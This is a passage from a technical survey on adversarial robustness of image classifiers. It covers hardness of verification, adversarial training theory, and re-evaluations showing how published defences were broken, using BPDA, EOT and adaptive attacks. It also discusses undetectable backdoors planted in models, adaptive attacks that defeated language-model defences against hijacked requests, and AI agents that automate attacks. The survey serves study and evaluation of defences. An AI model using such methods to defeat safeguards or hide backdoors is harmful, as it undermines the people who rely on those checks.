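In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the conflict between norms by training three copies of a network separately, one each on unaltered images, ℓ∞ changes and ℓ2 changes. Each copy can use its own learning rate and optimiser. A fourth copy holds a running average of their weights, and after an initial period the program regularly copies this average back to the other three so that they don't drift too far apart. Wang, Mo and colleagues report a better balance than earlier methods both between the two norms and between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

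### Comparing architectures and pretraining

The differences between ResNet-50 and the larger networks leave open how much transfer depends on the starting network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapts 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, to six small image datasets, always training with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. It varies the loss (ordinary adversarial training or TRADES) and how much of the network training can change. It then tests the networks against AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, on eleven common corruptions such as blur and snow, and on unaltered images.

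The top-ranked network was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network that had ordinary supervised pretraining on a large version of ImageNet and was then adapted with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over all datasets and conditions. On two of the datasets, the best networks stayed above 80% under every type of perturbation. Large convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention did better on average than pure attention networks of the same size. TRADES helped large networks most.

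Adversarial pretraining worked best when the later training was short or altered only the final layer. When the whole network was trained for 50 more epochs, ordinary supervised pretraining did better, and the best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth. A defender with little computing power for adaptation therefore stands to gain most from starting with a network that someone else has already made robust.

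The same study measures whether networks that do well under one type of perturbation also do well under others. The rank correlation between pairs of conditions averaged 0.795, with 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but ranks only compare networks with each other, so they could be consistent even if every network did badly against ℓ1 changes. The average also uses absolute values, so a strong negative correlation would count as much as a positive one. In addition, two of the five conditions are unaltered images and the ℓ∞ changes used in training, rather than new perturbations.

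### Robustness to a set and security in use

None of these failures refutes a robustness claim limited to a specified set of perturbations. If a network has 88% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, finding that four white pixels can fool it does not change that figure, because only failures within the 0.3 limit could lower it.

Attackers of deployed networks aren't restricted to an ℓ∞ ball. Kaufmann and colleagues mention advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Mądry and colleagues concluded from their results that "secure neural networks are within reach", but tests with one perturbation set can't support that conclusion. An attacker who can choose among Kaufmann's eight attacks would reduce the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy to at most 0.7%, compared with 38.9% under the usual ℓ∞ test. The 10.0% average therefore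 greatly overstates the network's accuracy against such an attacker.

Partial transfer is still useful because few attackers can choose freely among all possible changes. Some can make only one kind of change, and others can't test their changes on the network before using them. When the defender can't predict the attacker's method, average accuracy across attacks is a fairer guide than worst-case accuracy. Adversarial training raised this average from 1.6% to 10.0% on ResNet-50. Transfer can also be nearly complete between some pairs of norms. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ℓ∞ training gave 57.3% accuracy under ℓ2 changes, only 4.3 points less than ℓ2 training.

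Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images by 22 points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and doesn't require generating attacks, slightly improved that accuracy and raised a ResNet-50's score in the earlier benchmark from 13.2 to 23.2. ℓ2 training raised the score much more, but a defender who is mainly concerned about unfamiliar changes and needs to preserve accuracy on unaltered images might reasonably prefer AugMix.

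## What theory proves about restricted attackers

The failures described so far come from particular networks and attacks. A theorem can cover every network of a given kind, but most of the networks researchers know how to analyse are random, extremely wide or built by hand.

### Why the inner maximisation is NP-hard

An algorithm that quickly found the worst perturbation for every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

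In *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced an early complete verifier, Katz and colleagues turn such a list into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check the clause above:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and so is y. For every other choice of 0s and 1s, the sum is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The outputs for n clauses therefore add up to n only if all the clauses hold. An attacker could also make every clause appear to hold by setting every variable to ½, so Katz and colleagues add units that exclude values far from 0 and 1. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every variable is ½, so solving the formula amounts to attacking the network.

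Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in this proof and showed that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer. Their journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that it stays hard even if the weights take only three values, one of them zero. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states that maximising the loss itself over a box of allowed changes is also hard.

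Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easy in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, since it is already hard to tell whether the output ever rises above zero. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always estimate, to within a factor of about ln n, the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a network with n units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

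Restricting the number of inputs helps only if the number is tiny. The obvious exact method examines every linear piece of the network. A network with three inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 166,751 pieces, and a fourth input raises the maximum to about 4.1 million. Froese and colleagues show that no method can do fundamentally better on all networks, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time.

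### Worst cases and typical cases

These results don't show that the networks people train are hard to attack or verify. NP-hardness means no fast algorithm handles every network, and the proofs establish this using only networks that encode logical formulas. Tjeng and colleagues' solver determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images could be attacked on several trained networks. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, and their program had to split on far fewer than all of them. Verification time still grew quickly with the size of the perturbation set. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

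An attacker also has an easier task than the one in the theorems, because he doesn't need to find the exact maximum. Any adversarial example is enough, and if the attack fails on one image, he can try another.

One might hope that the hard networks are freaks whose weights line up perfectly, so that a little random noise would make them easy. Noise does have this effect on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that is slow on some artificial problems and fast in practice. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules this out for exact verification. His network uses four ReLUs per clause, and for a formula with m clauses its maximum output is

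(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of variables leaves false. He starts from formulas that either can be fully satisfied or always leave at least a tenth of their clauses false. Telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. The maximum is m/3 in one case and at most 0.3m in the other, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight shifts the output by about 0.009m on average, at most, which is less than the margin. The noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8).

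So an exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem allows the starting network to be chosen to be as difficult as possible, and training doesn't choose networks that way.

### Gradient attacks on random networks

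Most theorems in favour of gradient attacks concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) studies PGD on a network with one hidden layer, a smooth version of the ReLU and a squared loss. The attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most ε. If the layer is wide enough, and ε and the step size η are small enough, PGD very probably comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum of the loss in order 1/η² steps.

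In the proof, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so each step raises the loss until the attack reaches the surface. On the surface, the loss has no saddle points where the attack could get stuck, so the attack continues to a peak.

The theorem requires a width of order d^(5/2) for d inputs, or about 17 million units for an MNIST image, before any constants. The larger gap in the argument is that a local maximum may not be the highest one. To address this, Deng and colleagues rely on Mądry and colleagues' observation that the maxima have similar heights, so the theorem can't independently support the conjecture that PGD stands in for all first-order attacks. Deng and colleagues do find that scaling down the inputs and ε together brings the local maxima closer to each other.

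On random networks even one gradient step is usually enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

where the k weight vectors wᵢ are random with a length of about 1, each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is the activation function. The sign of f is the predicted class. For an input of length √d, three things hold with high probability: f is about 1 in size, its gradient has a length of about 1, and the gradient changes only at a rate of about 1/√d as the input moves.

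For d = 784, the input has length 28. Suppose f is 1 and the attacker moves a distance of 2 against the gradient. Under a linear approximation, f falls to −1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, curvature can shift that value by roughly ½ × (1/28) × 2² = 0.07, far too little to make f positive again. The attacker has changed the input by 7% of its length, and this percentage shrinks as d grows.

This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues add that their proof would also work with a single direction, the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, whatever the input. Their theorems allow very wide layers, but not ones whose width grows exponentially with d.

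*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to more activation functions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends it to random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activations. One step of bounded length changes the label with at least 95% probability. The required change is again about 1/√d of the input's length. No attack could do much better, because even a single random linear unit needs a change of that size.

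But gradient attacks were already expected to work on these networks. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training produces networks that resist one-step attacks, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. An evaluator needs to know how often a gradient attack misses the few adversarial examples left on a network trained to resist it, and none of the theorems in this section covers that case.

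### What adversarial training converges to

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, do analyse networks during adversarial training. Let A be the attack used in training and W the network's weights. L_A(W) is the average training loss on the images that A produces, and L_*(W) is the loss under the best possible attack. If the network is wide enough, training at some point reaches weights W_t with

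L_A(W_t) ≤ min over W of L_*(W) + τ

for any chosen tolerance τ. The minimum covers all weights within a certain distance of the random starting values.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the attack produces altered images and the network incurs a loss on them. A very wide network's output is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, so over many rounds gradient descent does nearly as well as any fixed set of weights in that region would have done on the same images. The most robust network in the region would have done well on them because every altered image stays inside the perturbation set.

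The left side of the inequality uses the trained network's loss under attack A alone, while the right side uses the loss of the most robust network in the region under the best attack. The theorem does not bound L_*(W_t), the trained network's own worst-case loss.

Gao and colleagues allow A to be any rule that keeps images inside the perturbation set, including one that leaves them unchanged. With that rule, adversarial training is ordinary training and L_A is the ordinary loss. The theorem still holds, although the network may have no robustness at all. When A is PGD, the theorem guarantees only that PGD will fail on the training images.

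Gao and colleagues write that adversarial training finds a classifier that is robust "under a given attack algorithm". They list as an open question whether the loss is also low for a larger family of attacks than the one used in training. PGD exposed the same gap in FGSM-trained networks.

The required width is also unrealistic. For H layers and a search region of size R, it grows as R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷. With H = 2, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is about 655 billion units per layer, ignoring constants. Showing that the right-hand side is small also requires showing that a robust network exists near the starting values. Gao and colleagues' argument for this generally needs a width exponential in the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced that requirement to a polynomial.

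Some extra capacity does seem unavoidable. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n well-separated points. Fitting them robustly, so that a small ball around each point also gets the right label, requires a VC dimension of at least order n·d, where d is the input dimension, so the capacity needed per point grows with d.

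### A high loss is not always an error

Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. Liu and colleagues' SDM attack addressed a measured case in which the perturbation with the higher loss left the model's prediction correct. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem comes from the formula itself.

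With many classes, a perturbation that leaves the predicted label correct can have a far higher loss than one that makes it wrong. With 1,000 classes, for example, a perturbation that gives the correct class a probability of 0.2% and no other class more than 0.1% has a loss of 6.2, while one that gives the correct class 49.9% and a wrong class 50.1% has a loss of only 0.70.

The cross-entropy is a smooth surrogate for the count of errors, which has no useful gradient. With suitable scaling, it is an upper bound on that count. A defender can therefore reduce errors by lowering the cross-entropy far enough, but an attacker can raise it without causing more errors.

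If the inner maximum is exact, an image whose true maximum loss is below 0.69 has no adversarial example, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual min-max objective voids all guarantees for the trained network. But training may lower an image's maximum loss from 6.2 to 3 without removing any errors. Their objection applies fully in testing.

Their solution gives the two sides different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises

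M_j = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

where f_j is the network's score for class j and f_y its score for the correct class. He then keeps the perturbation with the highest M_j. If that value is positive, he has an adversarial example. If the search was exact and the value isn't positive, none exists. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, but at the point the attacker found. One side's gain no longer equals the other's loss, so the game is not zero-sum.

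Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack already ran a separate search for each wrong class, but they analyzed only linear classifiers. This equivalence holds for any network. With 30 steps per class, Robey and colleagues' BETA attack came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks.

Correcting the training objective mainly prevented a late decline in robustness and did not raise the peak. Accuracy under 40-step PGD peaked at 45.91% and ended at 39.45% with ten-step PGD training, while with ten-step BETA training it peaked at 45.22% and ended at 45.00%. BETA still searches by following gradients, and finding the exact maximum of M_j remains NP-hard.

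### A forced choice between perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can withstand two types of perturbation at once. Training on a different mixture of perturbations cannot solve the problem for such data, although it might still fix the failures measured under unfamiliar norms.

Their data have two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the class in, say, 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. There are also many weak features, here 10,000, each of which is random noise with a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

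The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 0.04, which barely affects the strong feature but moves each weak feature's average from +0.02 to −0.02. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that total 2, which is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 200.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Average error under attack |
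|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.1% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1. This is because the attacks can make opposite classes look identical. After the ℓ∞ attack, inputs from class +1 still have a strong feature of +1 in 95% of cases, but their weak features average −0.02. The ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of inputs from class −1, so it is also +1 in 95% of cases, and their weak features also average −0.02. A classifier therefore answers +1 equally often on both sets of inputs, and its two error rates add up to 100%. For example, if it answers +1 on 70% of these inputs, it is wrong on 30% of those from class +1 and 70% of those from class −1.

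A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that mixing two norms doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier, but mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations does. The losses they measured on real networks fit this pattern.

Photographs don't split so neatly into one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, and Tramèr and Boneh describe the distribution they analyze as much simpler than real data. The conflict they measured on real images was only partial. The theorem makes such a conflict plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the measured loss better training could recover.

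### Attackers with limited computing time

Cryptographers limit an attacker's computing time but assume nothing about the attacker's method. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for at least some tasks, a classifier can be secure in this sense even though adversarial examples exist.

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures to protect a classifier that, for example, errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 60% under attack. They attach a signature to every input, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it doesn't match the input. An attacker who alters the input must forge a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. The error rate against efficient attackers therefore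 stays at about 5%. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one fits, which brings the error rate back to about 60%.

They also give a task where the classifier must always answer. The classifier's error is almost zero against efficient attackers and about 50% against unlimited ones, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

Conversely, if a classifier is more secure against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, then some problems in NP must be hard on average, provided that examples of the task are easy to generate. An unconditional proof of such a gap would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

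For a classifier like this, true robust accuracy would be too pessimistic. A complete verifier would correctly report that 60% of inputs are vulnerable, although nobody could exploit them in practice. However, photographs don't normally come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classification can benefit. Failing to break a network with PGD is also very weak evidence of security against efficient attackers, because the Square Attack is efficient too and succeeded on MNIST images that PGD had missed.

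### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Cryptography can also work against the evaluator. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), consider a dishonest party who trains a model for someone else and hides a backdoor in it, a secret way to change the model's answers with slight alterations to the input. They prove two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

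- Any model has a backdoored version that an evaluator cannot efficiently tell from the original by querying it.
- For certain training methods based on random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest party follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

The result for queries means that a model can have adversarial examples throughout its inputs and still pass every efficient, query-only test that a robust model would pass. More restarts or more varied attacks would not help if the tests remained efficient and query-only.

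Gradient attacks and verifiers read the model's weights, so that result does not cover them, but the one for random features does. The random-features result also limits what verifiers can prove. Suppose an efficient verifier could prove the honest version of a model safe on some input where the backdoored version has an adversarial example. A sound verifier could not prove the backdoored version safe on that input, so the difference in its answers would reveal the backdoor. Since no efficient algorithm can reveal it, the verifier must nearly always fail to prove the honest version safe there too.

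These theorems concern models that someone has deliberately sabotaged. They aren't evidence that ordinary adversarial training hides adversarial examples this well, and the attacks that exposed masked gradients in earlier networks found the failures quite easily. The theorems do rule out an efficient test that can establish the robustness of any model, whoever trained it. Defenders may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on defences that do this.

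## Re-evaluations of published defences

Attacking published defences again is the direct way to find out how often their reported robustness figures are wrong, which can't be worked out from theory. Since 2018, several groups have done this for many defences at a time. The most thorough re-evaluations use adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against one defence with full knowledge of how it works.

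### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-evaluated the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness, except for two with provable guarantees, which left nine. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence paper had set on the attacker, so a successful attack meant that the paper's own evaluation had been inadequate.

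Seven of the nine owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking that the design of the defence had built in. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly. These are the results for some of the nine:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
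| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Cascade adversarial training (ε = 0.015) | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Both defences that kept their accuracy were forms of adversarial training. The cascade method's developers had claimed little robustness for it because they had already attacked it properly.

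The re-evaluations relied mainly on two techniques. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is used against defences that have no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros, so a small change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. BPDA runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. If the defence is a filter that cleans up the image, its output looks much like its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps.

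The other technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), is used against randomised defences. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the network's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

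In the thermometer encoding paper, the adversarially trained network kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations generated on another network, which suggested that the white-box attack was weak. On re-evaluation, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was also much less robust than adversarial training alone. The training had used the same weak attack as the original evaluation, so the network had never learned to resist a stronger one.

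### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made the claims more reliable. They chose 13 defences, each to illustrate a different idea, from three leading conferences and reported the result for every one, and all 13 failed. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply.

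The k-winners-take-all defence, one of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept and makes the loss jump, so the gradient is informative only very close to the current point. The original evaluation used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current one at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

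*The Odds are Odd* proposes detecting adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the predicted class loses an unusual amount of its lead. The detector catches attacks that look for the smallest successful change because they stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the prediction. It also catches PGD, which makes the network abnormally confident, so that noise reduces the predicted class's lead by more than usual.

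To make attacked images look ordinary to the detector, Tramèr and colleagues altered each one until the network's class scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, or 10% in a more computationally demanding version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images but still raised alarms on some ordinary ones. Its developers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

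Tramèr and colleagues used known tools and needed no new mathematics. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those tested in the defence papers. They found that many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. They suspect that earlier re-evaluations were partly to blame, because those papers described only the final, successful attack and not how it was found.

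That history is a reason for caution about even careful self-tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a defence that classifies images by their distance from typical examples of each class and recomputes some of those examples for every batch. Its developer recognised that standard gradient attacks would overstate its robustness and built an attack that computes perturbations on several easier substitute networks. This is better practice than most of the 13 papers followed, but the same person still designed both the attack and the defence.

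### How much plain adversarial training lost

Adaptive attacks take so much work that nobody has run them on every defence. To cover more defences, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without adaptation on networks from 35 papers at leading conferences. Measured accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic networks. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. It also exceeded 10 points in seven of nine tests on randomised defences.

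The size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of defence. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, at ε = 8/255 or very close to it:

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.0 |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 58% | 53.42% | −4.6 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% | −3.0 |
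| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | −3.4 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% | −24.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.3 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | −40.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% | −33.9 |

Re-evaluation typically lowered the reported robust accuracy of models trained against PGD or a similar attack by three to five points. Feature scattering, interpolation and bilateral training are also forms of adversarial training, but their reported figures were unreliable, apparently because they replace the usual attack with a different way of generating perturbations.

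The highest published accuracies were the least reliable. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, six of the ten with the highest published accuracy lost more than 10 points. Seven networks had been reported as more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network but turned out to be less robust. One would expect this if papers get published for beating the record, because a badly flawed evaluation makes the record much easier to beat.

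Even plain adversarial training can lose more than three to five points when re-evaluated. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with early stopping fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, losing about a third of its published accuracy. Each of these drops is a minimum, since a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further.

One network trained to have provable guarantees on MNIST had a published accuracy under attack of 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. A verifier had already proved 93.32% of the images safe, so no future attack can lower the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

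Only one network's accuracy did not fall below its published figure. In its original paper, that network had been tested against PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the same result. The reliability of a published figure therefore depends on how extensively the network was attacked, as well as on the kind of defence.

### Purification by diffusion and compression

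Many recent defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. The defence is random and runs a network many times in a row, so it combines two of the properties that had caused attacks to fail in 2018.

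Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025, according to Talluri, that earlier evaluations had computed the gradient through the purification process incorrectly and tested too few random draws. With both mistakes corrected, robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate group confirmed the result with its own attack framework, DiffHammer.

Compression has held up better, at least so far. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, re-examined earlier claims, some of them Räber's own, that compressing and restoring an image protects the classifier. They attacked several compression methods with PGD and with adaptive variants, including one that computes gradients through a separate network trained to imitate the compression. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under the strongest attack they found:

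| Compression method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| ELIC | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

A high-realism method restores an image so that it looks like a natural photograph, inventing plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves on a tree, to replace what was lost. Räber and colleagues found that more realism consistently made the attacks less successful, and they conclude that gradient masking is not the reason.

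At 4/255, the accuracy of 34.50% is higher than the 27.6% that Croce and Hein measured for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. But Räber and colleagues used 10 PGD steps by default, while each gradient attack in AutoAttack takes 100 steps per run. One of the networks that Huang and colleagues tested looked robust after 10 steps but lost most of that accuracy by 200. The comparison is unfair to adversarial training until someone attacks these compression methods with many more steps. For now, the result is best read as showing that the defence kept part of its accuracy under its first serious attack.

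Defences for language models have often failed when re-evaluated, as defences for image classifiers did before them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 well-known defences against harmful or hijacked requests. The attackers tailored their method to each defence, and most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Testing the test

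So many evaluations have failed that it makes sense to check each one before believing its result, most simply by giving the attack more steps until accuracy stops falling. Huang and colleagues found that 17 of their 42 pretrained networks lost at least 20 points of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. Even 200 steps were sometimes too few. On five of the networks, they looked at images where a single step had much less effect than the gradient implied and later steps made up the difference. Of the images in this group that survived 200 steps, 27.9% failed at 500.

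An evaluator might have time to test only 11 of the 42 networks at length. Choosing the 11 with the highest accuracy after 10 steps would find five of the 17 fragile networks. Choosing by Huang and colleagues' measure, which compares 10 steps with a single step, would find 11 of the 17.

Convergence alone does not show that an attack is strong, because an attack can converge to a poor result. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed five signs of masked gradients, including a one-step attack beating one with many steps, and random sampling finding adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated a defence that showed none of the signs as free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake,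 especially for defences that add random noise inside the network, because these can mask gradients without showing the usual signs.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, describes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. They slightly modify the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack from the defence's original paper. If the attack can't find an example that must exist, its failure on the unmodified network is little evidence of robustness. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed.

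Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the natural ones. Zhou and colleagues' networks, trained specifically to hide planted examples from PGD, show how hard such examples can be to find.

Attack software can also be faulty. AttackBench compared more than 100 attack implementations and found programming errors that kept some of them from finding better perturbations, or from running at all. A defence tested only with a faulty implementation would look more robust than it is, and readers could not detect the error from its published accuracy.

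### The case for a standard test, and its limits

Croce and Hein point out that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines got their evaluations wrong. A fixed test with no tuning would have given a more accurate robustness figure for 48 of the 49 networks.

A fixed test also makes networks comparable. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench now scores nearly 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017. Because both scores come from the same test, that difference is much better evidence of progress than the claims in the original papers.

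A fixed test such as AutoAttack works well only on defences that fail in ways its designers anticipated. AutoAttack reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.50%, while an adaptive attack reduced that of a network with the same defence to 0.16%. (The two networks probably differ slightly, since their published accuracies do.) AutoAttack's result was enough to show that the robustness claim was wrong, but it still greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

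Researchers can also overfit a defence to a well-known test without cheating. They can run AutoAttack as often as they like during development, and they will keep the versions that score well. Some of those versions will be more robust, but others will only be harder for AutoAttack's four attacks to break. Adversarial training has the same weakness, except that an optimiser makes the selection instead of researchers. RobustBench's second-ranked network, which does worse against another attack than against AutoAttack, may be a mild example.

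Talluri lists the reliability of fixed tests among five unresolved contradictions in the literature. In practice, a fixed test is an easy way to reject bad claims and rank similar networks, and plain adversarial training varies little enough for that ranking to be meaningful. A defence based on a new mechanism needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

### Re-evaluation by AI agents

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give an agent the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and ask it to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The agent succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

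One re-evaluation began with more than 612,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 that certainly proposed a defence, came with code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. The defences from 46 papers, about one in five, did run, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, the study added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

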